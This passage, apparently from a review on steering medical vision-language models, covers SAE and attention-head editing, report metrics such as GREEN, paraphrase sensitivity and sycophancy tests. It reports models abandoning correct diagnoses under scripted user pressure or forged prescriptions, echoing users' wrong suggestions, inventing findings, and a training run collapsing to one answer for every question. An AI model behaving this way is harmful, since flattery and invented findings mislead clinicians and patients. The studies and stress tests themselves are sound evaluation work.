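To see the method at its best, Bouzid and colleagues chose 67 features, most of which had names with an F1 above 0.85. They also added some frequently active features, which had seemed easier to steer in early tests. For each feature, MAIRA-2 rewrote the reports for 7,906 chest X-ray studies. GPT-4o compared each steered report with the unsteered one and gave two scores from 0 to 1. The on-target score measures change towards the named concept, and the off-target score measures every other change in content.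 The team counted any score above 0.1 as a change, so a report could change on target only, off target only, in both ways or in neither. They report the shares for three of these four outcomes feature by feature.

| Outcome at α = 10 | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Only on-target changes | At most 11.3%, for a feature named for clear lungs |
| On-target and off-target changes | Varied by feature; 27.4% for pleural effusion |
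| Only off-target changes | The usual result of steering; for rib fractures, scoliosis and notification by telephone, over half of the reports had off-target changes and almost none had on-target ones |
| No change | About 35% across all features |

Some off-target changes were clinically serious. Pushing the feature for telephone notification added a collapsed lung and a second pleural effusion to one report, perhaps because radiologists telephone about urgent findings. Pushing the scoliosis feature added calcified lymph nodes and surgical wires to a normal report but did not add scoliosis.

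A dangerous edit can still get a perfect score. One original report mentioned a new opacity in the right lung that was "concerning for pneumonia". Steering with the clear-lungs feature changed the report to say that the lungs were clear and left the rest unchanged. GPT-4o gave this edit an on-target score of 1.0 and an off-target score of 0. The scores measure whether the report changed as intended, and nobody compared the result with the X-ray.

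The figures also somewhat understate how well steering worked. If a report already describes fluid around both lungs, steering towards pleural effusion should change nothing. If the original states only that nothing has changed since the last scan, a more detailed steered report will get a high off-target score. But these cases don't explain the invented findings. Bouzid and colleagues suggest that the SAE may not have separated the concepts properly, or that a better method would choose which tokens to edit and by how much. *Steer Where It Matters* (2026) raises the similar concern that, in general-purpose models, a fixed adjustment at every step may disturb many words that needed no correction, because only some words depend heavily on the image.

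Features that responded well to positive steering also tended to respond well to negative steering (rank correlation of 0.90). Frequently active features were somewhat easier to steer (correlation of 0.40 between activation frequency and on-target score).

### Scoring a generated report

Making a report mention a chosen concept does not necessarily make the report better. Researchers usually judge quality by comparing the generated report with the radiologist's, and three measures are common.

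*CheXbert F1* uses software to label the generated and reference reports for 14 observations, such as pneumothorax, and measures how well the labels agree. The micro-averaged version, which *RadPhi-3* (2024) describes, pools all the labels, so common findings affect the score most. Because the labels only record which observations are present, a report can place a finding on the wrong side of the chest without lowering its score.

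*RadGraph F1* compares a generated report with a reference report. Software turns each report into a graph of clinical entities (body parts and observations) and the relations between them, and the score measures how much the two graphs overlap. Versions of the metric differ in how strictly the relations have to match, so scores from different papers are often not comparable.

*GREEN*, which *GREEN* (2024) introduced, uses a language model to match the findings in the two reports and classify the errors. The six types are a false finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that the radiologist did not make, and a missing comparison. Only clinically significant errors count towards the score:

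$$\mathrm{GREEN}=\frac{M}{M+E}$$

Here $M$ is the number of matched findings and $E$ the number of significant errors. The score is 0 if nothing matches.

A missed finding lowers a report's GREEN score more than an invented one does. Suppose the radiologist reports three findings, and the model gets two right, misses the third and invents one. The score is 2/4, or 0.50. If steering recovers the missing finding but adds a second invented one, the score rises to 3/5, or 0.60, although there are still two errors. In general, recovering one finding raises the score if steering adds fewer than 1/GREEN new errors, where GREEN is the score before steering. A report that scores 0.28 would therefore score higher even if steering added three false findings for the one it recovered.

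According to *RadAgent* (2026), GREEN also fails to distinguish normal findings from abnormal ones, so a template full of normal statements can score well while missing the important abnormality. In *Exploring the Design Space of 3D MLLMs for CT Report Generation* (2025), adding stock statements about normal findings to CT reports raised the mean GREEN score from 0.392 to 0.470. RaTEScore, another clinical measure, hardly changed (0.599 to 0.601), and BLEU, which counts matching word sequences, fell from 0.264 to 0.207.

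### Choosing features by their effect on errors

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used SAE features to reduce errors in reports from the chest X-ray models RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne. They chose the features by switching them off one at a time and counting how the number of errors changed.

1. They recorded each model's internal vectors while it wrote reports for 3,000 training studies, and trained SAEs with 32,768 features, 64 of them active at a time. They steered RadVLM at four of its 36 layers.
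2. In each of these layers, they kept about 500 features whose average activation differed most between the reports with the most errors and those with the fewest.
3. They set each of these features to 0 in turn, had the model rewrite the reports for 100 validation studies, and counted the GREEN errors again.
4. If errors of some type became less common without the feature, it went on the suppress list for that type. If they became more common, it went on the boost list. A feature that ended up on both lists was only suppressed.
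5. They tried different numbers of features and strengths on 200 other validation cases, then ran the best setting once on the test set.

The screening score for feature $j$ and error type $t$ is

$$\Delta_t^{(j)}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(E_t(a_i^{(j)})-E_t(b_i)\right)$$

where $b_i$ is the ordinary report for study $i$, $a_i^{(j)}$ is the report with the feature switched off, and $E_t$ counts errors of type $t$. One RadVLM feature had a score of −0.16 for false findings, which means 16 fewer of them in 100 reports.

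The screening showed that no single feature or direction controls false findings. Of the 500 candidates in one layer, 80 reduced false findings when switched off but increased missed findings. Because the same feature could reduce one type of error and increase another, there are separate lists for each type of error.

### Editing without the reconstruction error

When the model writes a new report, the SAE encodes each token's vector $\mathbf{h}$ as a list of activations $\mathbf{z}$. The edited list $\mathbf{z}'$ sets suppressed features to 0, doubles boosted ones and leaves the rest alone. The obvious next step would be to decode $\mathbf{z}'$ and blend the result into the model's state:

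$$\mathbf{h}'=(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{h}+\alpha\,\mathrm{decode}(\mathbf{z}')$$

However, an SAE never rebuilds a vector exactly, so this also blends in its mistakes. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues instead decode the list before and after the edit, and add only the difference:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\alpha\,\big(\mathrm{decode}(\mathbf{z}')-\mathrm{decode}(\mathbf{z})\big)$$

In a small invented example, the vector is (3, 2, 1) and the SAE has only two features, with directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so it cannot represent the third number. The first feature is on the suppress list, the second is on the boost list, and $\alpha$ is 0.2.

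| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Activations $\mathbf{z}$ | (3, 2) |
| decode($\mathbf{z}$) | (3, 2, 0) |
| Edited activations $\mathbf{z}'$ | (0, 4) |
| decode($\mathbf{z}'$) | (0, 4, 0) |
| Difference | (−3, +2, 0) |
| New state, adding the difference | (2.4, 2.4, 1.0) |
| New state, blending in decode($\mathbf{z}'$) | (2.4, 2.4, 0.8) |

Both methods change the first two numbers as intended, but blending also unintentionally shrinks the third. The two results always differ by $\alpha(\mathrm{decode}(\mathbf{z})-\mathbf{h})$, the SAE's reconstruction error times the steering strength. This error cancels out when only the difference between the edited and original decodings is added to the model's state.

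In RadVLM's steered layers, the cosine similarity between original and rebuilt vectors was between 0.97 and 0.99. At 0.97, the rebuilt vector misses a component about a quarter as long as the original. Reports written with the blending method got sharply worse once $\alpha$ reached 0.25.

Unlike the edit in MAIRA-2, this one also depends on how active the feature already is. Doubling an activation of 0 leaves it at 0, so boosting can't add a feature to a sentence where it is inactive. The edits are also small. At RadVLM's setting of 0.2, a suppressed feature keeps 80% of its contribution to the state and a boosted one gets 120%.

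### Results on three models

The test set had 3,314 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used a composite score weighted 40% GREEN, 30% RadGraph F1, 20% CheXbert F1 and 10% BERTScore, a measure of general similarity in wording. They also applied the RadVLM features without retraining to 3,307 X-rays from IU-Xray, an Indiana University collection.

| Model and test set | GREEN | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 | Composite | Composite gain |
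|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadVLM, MIMIC-CXR | 27.7 → 28.8 | 18.6 → 21.0 | 47.7 → 50.3 | 31.5 → 33.2 | 1.7 points (5.4%) |
| LLaVA-Rad, MIMIC-CXR | 28.5 → 31.4 | 16.8 → 19.4 | 53.3 → 52.6 | 33.3 → 35.7 | 2.4 points (7.2%) |
| CheXOne, MIMIC-CXR | 22.3 → 24.9 | 18.9 → 20.2 | 35.5 → 38.7 | 25.0 → 29.2 | 4.2 points (17.0%) |
| RadVLM, IU-Xray | 49.7 → 53.6 | 24.7 → 28.9 | 49.2 → 47.0 | 46.5 → 49.0 | 2.5 points (5.4%) |

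The percentage gains look larger than the point gains because the starting scores are low. The 17% for CheXOne is doubtful. Applying the stated weights to its separate scores gives a starting composite of 26.6 instead of 25.0, which would make the gain 2.6 points, or about 10%. In the other rows, any mismatch is about the same before and after steering, so it hardly affects the gain.

Steering takes much less computation than further training. For RadVLM, finding the features took about 27 hours of processor time, while training a version of the model by reinforcement learning took roughly 350. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues say that the gains from steering are moderate compared with those from training, and they don't propose it as a replacement.

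### Fewer omissions, more inventions

The aim was to reduce hallucination, but RadVLM's steered reports on MIMIC-CXR contained more false findings than before.

| Significant errors, RadVLM | MIMIC-CXR | IU-Xray |
|---|---|---|
| False finding | 5,305 → 6,417 | 2,140 → 2,363 |
| Missing finding | 7,888 → 7,234 | 6,498 → 5,648 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 → 1,208 | 203 → 279 |
| Wrong severity | 881 → 953 | 310 → 245 |
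| False or missing comparison | 265 → 202 | 414 → 317 |
| **Total** | **15,379 → 16,014** | **9,565 → 8,852** |

On MIMIC-CXR, steering raised false findings by 21%, or about one extra for every three reports, and total errors by 635. GREEN still rose because a recovered finding raises the score more than a new content error lowers it. At RadVLM's starting score, it would take three or four new content errors to cancel the benefit of one recovered finding, and steering added about two for each finding it recovered. On IU-Xray, total errors fell.

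Nooralahzadeh and colleagues interpret the change as more complete reporting with some repeated template phrases. They argue that a missed pneumothorax does more harm than a redundant remark about the heart. That is reasonable, but the errors in the table are ones that GREEN had classed as clinically significant. Some of the "false" findings may also be real. Kobayashi and colleagues found that radiologists' reports left out many enlarged hearts visible on the image, and GREEN would count a correct mention of one as an error. Distinguishing real findings from false ones would require annotations of the images themselves.

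GREEN errors also determined which features to suppress and boost, and GREEN makes up the largest part of the composite score. The test patients were new, so the method did not just memorise cases, but any bias in GREEN affects both the choice of features and the final score. The team replies that RadGraph F1, CheXbert F1 and RadCliQ, a measure calibrated to radiologists' preferences, improved as well, but this is only partly reassuring. CheXbert F1 fell for LLaVA-Rad, and for RadVLM on IU-Xray. RadCliQ is partly calculated from RadGraph and CheXbert scores, so it isn't independent evidence, and the team acknowledges that it penalises added content less than missed content.

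Individual reports show the same mixture. In one IU-Xray case, steering restored a mention of a dialysis catheter that the model had left out, and GREEN rose from 0.17 to 0.80. In another, steering added a false finding of a collapsed vertebra, and GREEN fell from 1.00 to 0.50. In a third, the radiologist had noted a borderline-enlarged heart and a dense nodule in the right lung. The steered report described the heart more accurately, and GREEN rose from 0 to 0.75, even though the report still missed the nodule and described the lungs as clear.

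### Controls without reliable names

To the extent that the method works, it doesn't depend on knowing what any feature means. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues named 12 features after reading the passages where each was most active, but they offer the names only as hypotheses, and several are hard to trust.

One feature responded most strongly to mentions of old rib fractures and an implanted nerve stimulator, so its suggested name was "incidental findings". But it was active in all 9,951 reports that the team examined, most of which can hardly have mentioned such things. Another feature was most active when the model kept repeating that there was a prosthetic aortic valve. The screening put this feature on the boost list because switching it off added 30 false findings in 100 reports, although someone who read only the repetitive passages would probably have put it on the suppress list. The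 team called it a brake on repetition. However, it was clearly active in only 43 of the 9,951 reports, so the whole effect in a sample of 100 may have come from one report that went wrong, or from weak activity below the team's threshold.

In the last of the four layers, switching off 494 of the 500 candidate features increased false findings. It seems unlikely that nearly all of them specifically prevent false findings, and removing almost any feature from that layer may simply disrupt the model. A comparison with randomly chosen features would help show how much of the benefit depends on which features are selected.

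Conversely, a signal can be meaningful but useless for control. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) studied text-only medical language models. Their internal activations contained signals that distinguished hallucinated answers from correct ones, but steering with those signals did not reduce hallucination, whether researchers edited individual neurons or shifted activations along the average difference between the two kinds of answer.

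### What the three models have in common

Feature numbers in one SAE have no counterpart in another, so Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared what the features do. For the top 100 features on each list, they worked out what share mainly affected each of four error types. They then measured the overlap between two models' shares, $\pi^{(a)}$ and $\pi^{(b)}$:

$$J=\frac{\sum_t\min\big(\pi_t^{(a)},\pi_t^{(b)}\big)}{\sum_t\max\big(\pi_t^{(a)},\pi_t^{(b)}\big)}$$

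The overlap was 0.65 to 0.75 for boosted features and 0.41 to 0.58 for suppressed ones. The team concludes that the models share good reporting patterns, such as going through the anatomy in order, but fail in different ways. A developer could perhaps apply knowledge about boosting from one model to another, but would have to find the features to suppress for each model.

The evidence for shared mechanisms is weaker than this suggests. Two models would have an overlap of 0.67 even if 60% of one model's features mainly affected false findings and 40% missing findings, and the other model had the reverse. Two models could also get a high score because switching features off tends to cause false findings in both, whatever the features represent. The confidence intervals come from only four layers, and for RadVLM and CheXOne the intervals for boosted and suppressed features overlap.

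### Steering a model towards abstaining

Sometimes the best correction is for the model to give no diagnosis at all. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, looked for the parts of a model that make it answer when the image does not contain enough evidence. They worked with attention heads instead of SAE features. Each layer of the decoder has several heads, which copy information between tokens, and each head adds its own output $\mathbf{o}$ to the residual stream. Scaling that output by a factor $s$ gives

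$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+(s-1)\,\mathbf{o}$$

so an $s$ close to 0 switches the head off and leaves the others in place.

The team took questions that a model had answered correctly and blacked out the part of the image that contained the answer. The prompt allowed the reply "unknown", which was now correct. They first weakened whole layers to find where this made "unknown" more likely, then switched off individual attention heads in those layers. They kept the heads that strongly affected abstaining but had little effect on answers about intact images. In Hulu-Med 4B, a medical model with 1,152 heads, six met both conditions. The team calls them "brake heads", a confusing name, because switching them off makes the model abstain more.

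The table shows results on SLAKE, a collection of questions about medical images. Accuracy on intact images was 100% before the edit because of how the team chose the questions.

| Model | "Unknown" on masked images, no edit | Random heads off | Selected heads off | Accuracy on intact images after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med 4B | 37.9% | 45.5% | 65.2% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.4% | 47.7% | 55.3% | 93.2% |
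| InternVL3.5 4B | 22.6% | 16.1% | 32.3% | 88.9% |

The selected heads had a larger effect than random ones in all three models. However, the InternVL percentages are consistent with a test set of only 31 questions, which would make the gain three questions. Zhu and colleagues describe the damage to ordinary answers as minimal, but Hulu-Med lost 9.3 points of accuracy on intact images. Training the same model to say "unknown" when it should abstain raised abstention less, to 54.6%, but lowered accuracy by only 3.0 points.

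They also tried adding noise to the relevant region instead of hiding it. With the weakest noise, switching off the same six heads raised the share of "unknown" answers from 1.8% to 35.5%. The experiment did not establish whether the noisy images were still readable, so it is unclear whether this is an improvement. If they were readable, the edit made the model refuse questions it could have answered.

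Zhu and colleagues used a similar search to find heads that lead a model to follow a false statement in its prompt. When a false statement preceded the question, Hulu-Med 4B followed it in 44.6% of its answers on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images. Switching off six heads reduced this to 14.4%. The selection of heads partly transferred between models. Using Hulu-Med's selection in InternVL, or the reverse, increased resistance to false statements by 2.8 to 18.0 points. The heads for abstaining did not transfer. On SLAKE, Hulu-Med's selection had no effect in InternVL, and InternVL's made Hulu-Med abstain slightly less often, so a developer would have to repeat the search for abstention heads in every model.

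## Steering with the prompt

Editing features or attention heads requires access to a model's internal state. Most users can change only the prompt, meaning the text and images they supply with a request. A prompt is easy to write, but its effects are hard to predict, because the model's output may change with irrelevant wording or stay the same when important wording changes.

### What a prompt can set

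*ModaLens* (2026) tests how much a model's answers depend on the image when the model also has the radiologist's report. Its prompt has a typical layout, with the image first, then the report after the label "Report:", and then the question after the label "Question:".

A generative model receives the task, the finding in question, the patient's clinical history and any previous report as text tokens, and any previous scan as additional image tokens. Instructions about the output format are also text, and they can set the order in which the model writes its answer. If the format puts the diagnosis first, the model produces it before writing any reasons.

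This design has no built-in way to separate evidence, opinion and instructions. A temperature of 39°C, a neighbour's guess that a lump is harmless and an instruction to answer in one word all pass through the same layers, and the model learns to treat them differently only through training. In a contrastive model, the text encoder compresses the whole prompt into one vector, which leaves even less capacity for instructions.

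A prompt gives good control if the output changes as the user intends and stays the same under changes that should not matter. Rewording "Is there an effusion?" as "Does this X-ray show an effusion?" should not change the answer, but asking "Can an effusion be ruled out?" should reverse it. Both kinds of test are necessary, because a model that answers "yes" to everything would pass a test that only checks whether answers stay the same under rewording.

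### When a paraphrase changes the answer

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, measured this stability with 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. GPT-4 paraphrased the questions. GPT-5-mini then kept only paraphrases that should have the same yes-or-no answer as the original for every possible X-ray, which left 92,856. A question $q$ with paraphrases $P(q)$ counts as flipped if any paraphrase changes the model's answer $M$:

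$$\mathrm{Flip}(q)=\mathbf{1}\big[\exists\,p\in P(q):M(p)\neq M(q)\big]$$

This measure rises with the number of paraphrases. If each of four paraphrases had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, at least one would change it for 18.5% of questions. The table therefore gives the share of individual paraphrases that changed the answer.

| Model | MIMIC-CXR (US) | PadChest (Spain) | VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) |
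|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 6.7% | 13.1% | 12.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 10.6% | 17.8% | 12.4% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 11.5% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 9.9% | n/a | 12.4% |
| CheXOne | 13.3% | 10.3% | 14.7% |
| RadFM | 36.8% | 27.0% | n/a |

Larger models and newer versions were not reliably more consistent. General-purpose models were also inconsistent, with flip rates of 19.3% for GPT-5-mini and 22.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on 500 MIMIC-CXR questions chosen because they caused many flips.

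The kind of rewording affected answers more than the choice between most of the models. Using a synonym, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", changed 6–8% of answers, and restructuring the sentence changed 10–15%. Changing how the question asks about presence, such as from "Is there X?" to "Can X be identified?", changed 25–35%. Some of these changed answers may be defensible, since a radiologist can suspect a finding without being able to identify it. GPT-5-mini judged which paraphrases were equivalent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with 91.6% of the 500 judgments it checked.

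Even the formality of a question can affect a model's answer. In MedGemma 4B, Sadanandan and Behzadan found an SAE feature with an activation of 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?". The model was more likely to answer "no" when the feature was active. In 158 cases where a paraphrase had changed the answer, they removed the resulting change in the feature's activation. This restored the original answer in 23 cases (15%), so the feature explains only some of the changed answers.

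Consistent answers are not evidence that a model uses the image. On questions about whether a finding was present, MedGemma 27B flipped its answer less often than the 4B version (9.4% against 18.2%), but it also gave the same answer more often when a blank image replaced the X-ray (85.0% against 66.4%). Sadanandan and Behzadan interpret this as a trade-off between consistency and visual grounding. The evidence for a trade-off is weak, because the larger model is less consistent than the smaller one on MIMIC-CXR in the table above. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) reports that the stability of a medical model's verdict is independent of its visual grounding.

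A model's answer can depend more on the format of a question than on its wording. Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, gave four open models multiple-choice questions about mammograms. Replacing specialised terms with neutral ones, such as "mammogram" with "image", changed 5–22% of answers about the BI-RADS category and 3–38% of answers about breast density. Shuffling the options and adding fillers such as "Not Assessable" changed 40–99%.

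Option order was only part of the cause. Qwen2-VL-7B changed 99% of its BI-RADS answers, often to a filler option or "None of the above". None of the models did better than always choosing the most common BI-RADS category, so the new format may mostly have replaced one guess with another.

### "Effusion" and "no effusion"

Contrastive models have trouble distinguishing the presence of a finding from its absence. *CXR-Retrieve* (2026) explains that text denying a finding still names it, so a search for X-rays without an effusion can return X-rays with one. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) examined this problem in CheXagent, using 99 prompts that affirmed or denied a pleural effusion in different ways.

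The problem also affects diagnosis with paired prompts, the method CheXzero uses. Let $\mathbf{l}_+$ and $\mathbf{l}_-$ be the vectors for "pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion", and $\mathbf{v}$ the image vector, all scaled to length 1. The difference between the two similarity scores has a limit:

$$|s_+-s_-|=|\mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{l}_+-\mathbf{l}_-)|\le\lVert\mathbf{l}_+-\mathbf{l}_-\rVert$$

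Suppose the text encoder gives the two prompts a cosine similarity of 0.995, so their vectors are 0.1 apart. With a temperature of 0.1, the probability of an effusion must fall between 0.27 and 0.73, however large the effusion on the X-ray.

Negation in radiology is often more specific than "absent". *NAST* (2026) points out that it may apply to severity or location, as in "No large pleural effusion", which does not rule out a small one. The paper reports that negation-aware training made CLIP-based medical models better at distinguishing affirmed from negated statements, without weakening their general image-text matching. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) also retrains chest X-ray models to distinguish presence from absence.

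Negated paraphrases are also hard to write, because negation often changes the answer to the question. GPT-5-mini rejected 93.3% of the negated paraphrases in PSF-Med for this reason. Without such a check, a benchmark would often mark a model wrong for correctly changing its answer.

### Mentioning a scan without supplying it

A prompt can also imply that evidence exists when it does not. *Prompts Without Evidence* (Vu and Balloccu, 2026) tested this on 12 VLMs with data from two studies. In FOR2107, a German study, the models had to distinguish 701 people with active major depression from 1,071 without it. In OASIS-3, an American study, they had to distinguish 487 people with cognitive decline from 849 without it. Vu and Balloccu converted each person's clinical record into text and left out obvious giveaways, such as suicidal thoughts.

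MRI is weak evidence for these diagnoses. An earlier search on FOR2107 tried about 4 million machine-learning models, with several kinds of MRI and other risk data, and reached an accuracy of at most 62%. A large improvement from adding a scan would therefore be suspicious. Vu and Balloccu compared five conditions:

1. *Text only.* The model receives the clinical record.
2. *MRI mentioned.* The instructions also refer to "their MRI data (brain parcellation volume, visualization of brain regions)", but no such data follow.
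3. *Real image.* The prompt adds a picture of the person's brain scan.
4. *Image and measurements.* It also adds the volumes of brain regions as text.
5. *Swapped image.* A photograph of a dog or a stylised drawing of a brain replaces the scan, and everything else stays the same.

The table shows F1 scores for detecting depression in some of the models. Random guessing at the true rate of depression would score 0.40.

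| Model | Text only | MRI mentioned | Real image | Image and measurements | Swapped image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.153 | 0.728 | 0.680 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.064 | 0.480 | 0.722 | 0.677 | 0.675 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.000 | 0.255 | 0.296 | 0.252 | 0.399 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.546 | 0.280 | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.365 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.828 | 0.844 | 0.846 | 0.845 | 0.848 |

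For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, mentioning the MRI produced the whole improvement. Ministral-3-3B improved further with a real scan, but did equally well when an unrelated picture replaced it. The swap did not remove all the MRI information, because the brain measurements remained in the text. The largest model hardly changed in any condition.

The mention seems to have worked mainly by making the small models more likely to diagnose depression. With text only, Qwen2.5-VL-3B identified 8.3% of the people with depression and raised no false alarms. With the mention added, it identified 62.3%, and the reported precision implies about 380 more correct diagnoses and about 60 false alarms. Its estimated probability of depression rose for both patients and healthy people. The mention added no information about the individual, so the clinical record must already have contained much of the information needed.

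Mentioning the MRI in the prompt can also hurt performance. On OASIS-3, it lowered the F1 of InternVL3.5-14B from 0.773 to 0.584. The model then identified 95.3% of the people with cognitive decline, but most of its positive diagnoses were wrong.

Vu and Balloccu tested whether any added sentence would have this effect by trying two others, one falsely stating that functional MRI (fMRI) data were available and one about the weather. On FOR2107, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an F1 of 0.702 with the fMRI sentence and 0.056 with the weather sentence. For Ministral-3-3B, the scores were 0.361 and 0.031. The effect therefore depended on what the sentence claimed. Telling the model that it was an expert psychiatrist did not reproduce the effect, and slightly lowered the probability of depression in a test on 15 patients.

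A clinical psychologist also rated 48 of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's explanations on a four-point scale for how closely they followed the supplied information. Explanations written with the scan and measurements averaged about 2.8, compared with 2.1 for those written from text only. Both groups included clinical details that the psychologist could not verify from the input. The result is preliminary because there was only one rater, but it suggests that adding a scan can make explanations look better without making them reliable.

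Vu and Balloccu then tried to repair Qwen2.5-VL-3B by preference training, which makes the preferred output in each pair more likely. They built 17,202 pairs from OASIS-3. The preferred output was a correct answer written from text alone, and the rejected one mentioned MRI findings or brain measurements. They tested the trained model on FOR2107.

| Condition | F1 before training | F1 after training |
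|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.153 | 0.459 |
| MRI mentioned | 0.728 | 0.496 |
| Image and measurements | 0.723 | 0.477 |

After the training, the model stopped referring to MRI, and mentioning MRI in the prompt made little difference to its score. Text-only performance improved, but all three scores ended only slightly above guessing. The training penalised references to MRI even when the prompt included a scan, so it didn't teach the model to distinguish a real scan from a mere mention of one. Because the preferred outputs were always correct, the experiment can't separate the effect of avoiding MRI language from that of learning the right answers.

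### Users who suggest the wrong answer

Users put their own opinions into prompts too. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *EchoBench*, tested 24 VLMs on multiple-choice diagnoses for 2,122 medical images, with prompts in which the user favoured a wrong option. They wrote ten prompts for each of nine kinds of bias, three for each group of users:

- Patients cited a website, a friend or relative, or a hospital in a more developed region.
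- Medical students cited a textbook, a senior doctor or a case they remembered.
- Physicians cited their own experience, a recent case or the supposed agreement of their colleagues.

The sycophancy rate is the share of answers that match the user's wrong suggestion. It includes cases where the model would have chosen that option anyway, so the table also shows how often the answer changed. The last column gives the rate after the researchers added one example of blind agreement and one of independent reasoning to the prompt.

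| Model | Accuracy without a suggestion | Sycophancy rate | Answers changed | Sycophancy rate with two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.7% | 46.0% | 37.2% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.3% | 59.2% | 50.6% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.4% | 58.4% | 49.9% | 36.6% |
| Grok-2-Vision | 54.9% | 90.0% | 75.0% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 48.1% | 38.5% | 26.1% | 32.1% |
| MedDr (medical) | 52.5% | 58.5% | 58.3% | 50.3% |
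| LLaVA-Med 1.5 (medical) | 32.8% | 98.8% | 70.7% | 96.1% |

These rates probably overstate ordinary sycophancy because Yuan and colleagues kept only prompts that had worked in preliminary trials. Developers have since replaced the commercial models, which date from 2025 or earlier.

Despite its medical training, LLaVA-Med was more sycophantic and less accurate than LLaVA 1.5, a related general model with a sycophancy rate of 55.4%. Yuan and colleagues attribute the poor results of medically trained models mainly to a failure to follow instructions.

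The results don't clearly support their further conclusion that models are especially vulnerable to authority. In 67.1% of cases, GPT-4.1 followed a student who cited a senior doctor. It followed a physician who cited long experience in only 50.3%, about as often as a patient who cited a friend or relative (48.7%).

The two examples lowered the rate for every model, and most for those already good at following instructions. A plain instruction to rely on the image and verify the user's claims worked nearly as well for GPT-4.1, reducing its rate to 35.4%. Neither remedy reduced accuracy on neutral questions.

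A model should still accept a correction when the user is right. In a separate test, Yuan and colleagues told models the correct answer after they made a mistake. Gemini 2.0 Flash corrected 96.0% of its errors and GPT-4.1 only 17.4%, although the two had nearly the same sycophancy rate. A single measure of agreeableness would therefore miss that GPT-4.1 was easy to mislead within a question but hard to correct afterwards.

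### Pressure after a correct answer

More recent tests contradict the model after it answers. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) used 400 yes-or-no questions from VQA-RAD. After a correct answer, a scripted user insisted on the opposite for up to ten turns. Across conversations with and without a forged document, four open models abandoned 80.1% of their correct answers, ranging from 54.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B to 99.6% for MedGemma 4B. About two-thirds of the changes came after the first objection.

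In half the conversations, the user attached a fabricated prescription that stated the wrong answer. The effect depended on the model. When the user insisted without claiming authority, the prescription raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate from 45.9% to 89.6%. When the user cited specialists, it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's rate from 77.7% to 50.9%. Models sometimes dismissed the document and still gave the correct answer, but in 40% of those conversations they later switched to the wrong one. *Position, Not Provenance* examines a related case, in which the inserted material is reasoning with a source label.

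Some of these changes may reflect instability more than deference. When Qwen3-VL-8B's first answer was wrong, the user in the same script defended that answer. Without the prescription, the model still switched to the correct answer on 47% of these questions.

In *To Agree or To Be Right?*, Aranya and Desai (2026) also tested Qwen3-VL-8B and found no resistance. They challenged each correct answer in three separate conversations, citing a senior radiologist, a panel of five radiologists and a clinical guideline, and counted a model as resistant on a question only if it kept its answer all three times. By this measure, IDEFICS2, an older general model, was resistant on 30.3% of the VQA-RAD questions it had answered correctly. Yet Qwen3-VL-8B was the most resistant of the four models that Ahmed and colleagues tested. A resistance score is therefore hard to interpret without the exact prompts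 and the rule for counting a change.

Aranya and Desai argue that models that hallucinate less are more sycophantic. They compared six models and based their measure of hallucination on how uncertain a model's wording is when the image is slightly or heavily blurred. This is not enough evidence to establish a general trade-off.

System prompts, the standing instructions that developers set, can have opposite effects on different models, so a safety instruction that works for one model needs to be tested again on the next. Ahmed and colleagues added a statement to the system prompt that all documents were synthetic and that no answer would affect real care. When the user cited specialists but attached no document, this statement lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of abandoned answers from 77.8% to 47.3% but raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 91.1% to 98.1%.

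### Making prompts more reliable

**Fixed templates.** Software can convert every question to one standard form before the model receives it. Sadanandan and Behzadan used "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?", which reduced MedGemma 4B's flip rate on a set of MIMIC-CXR questions from 15.6% to 12.4%. Accuracy fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.6%. Some paraphrases evidently did not reach the same form, since identical questions would have produced no flips. Setting the formality feature to 0 instead reduced the flip rate to 10.8%, and combining the two methods reduced it to 9.2%, with an accuracy of 76.1%. A template also applies any bias in its wording to every question, and this one uses formal wording, which inclined the model towards "no".

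**Prompt ensembles.** A system can ask the model several versions of a question and combine the answers, for example by majority vote. This should help when only a few wordings cause errors, but not when most wordings cause the same error. Fytas and colleagues used several phrases for each finding in their zero-shot tests and still got below-chance results.

**Training on paraphrases.** Developers can also train the model to give the same answer however a question is worded. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this for MedGemma 4B with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When the loss rewarded only consistency, the model learned to give the same answer to every question, so the final version also rewarded correct answers.

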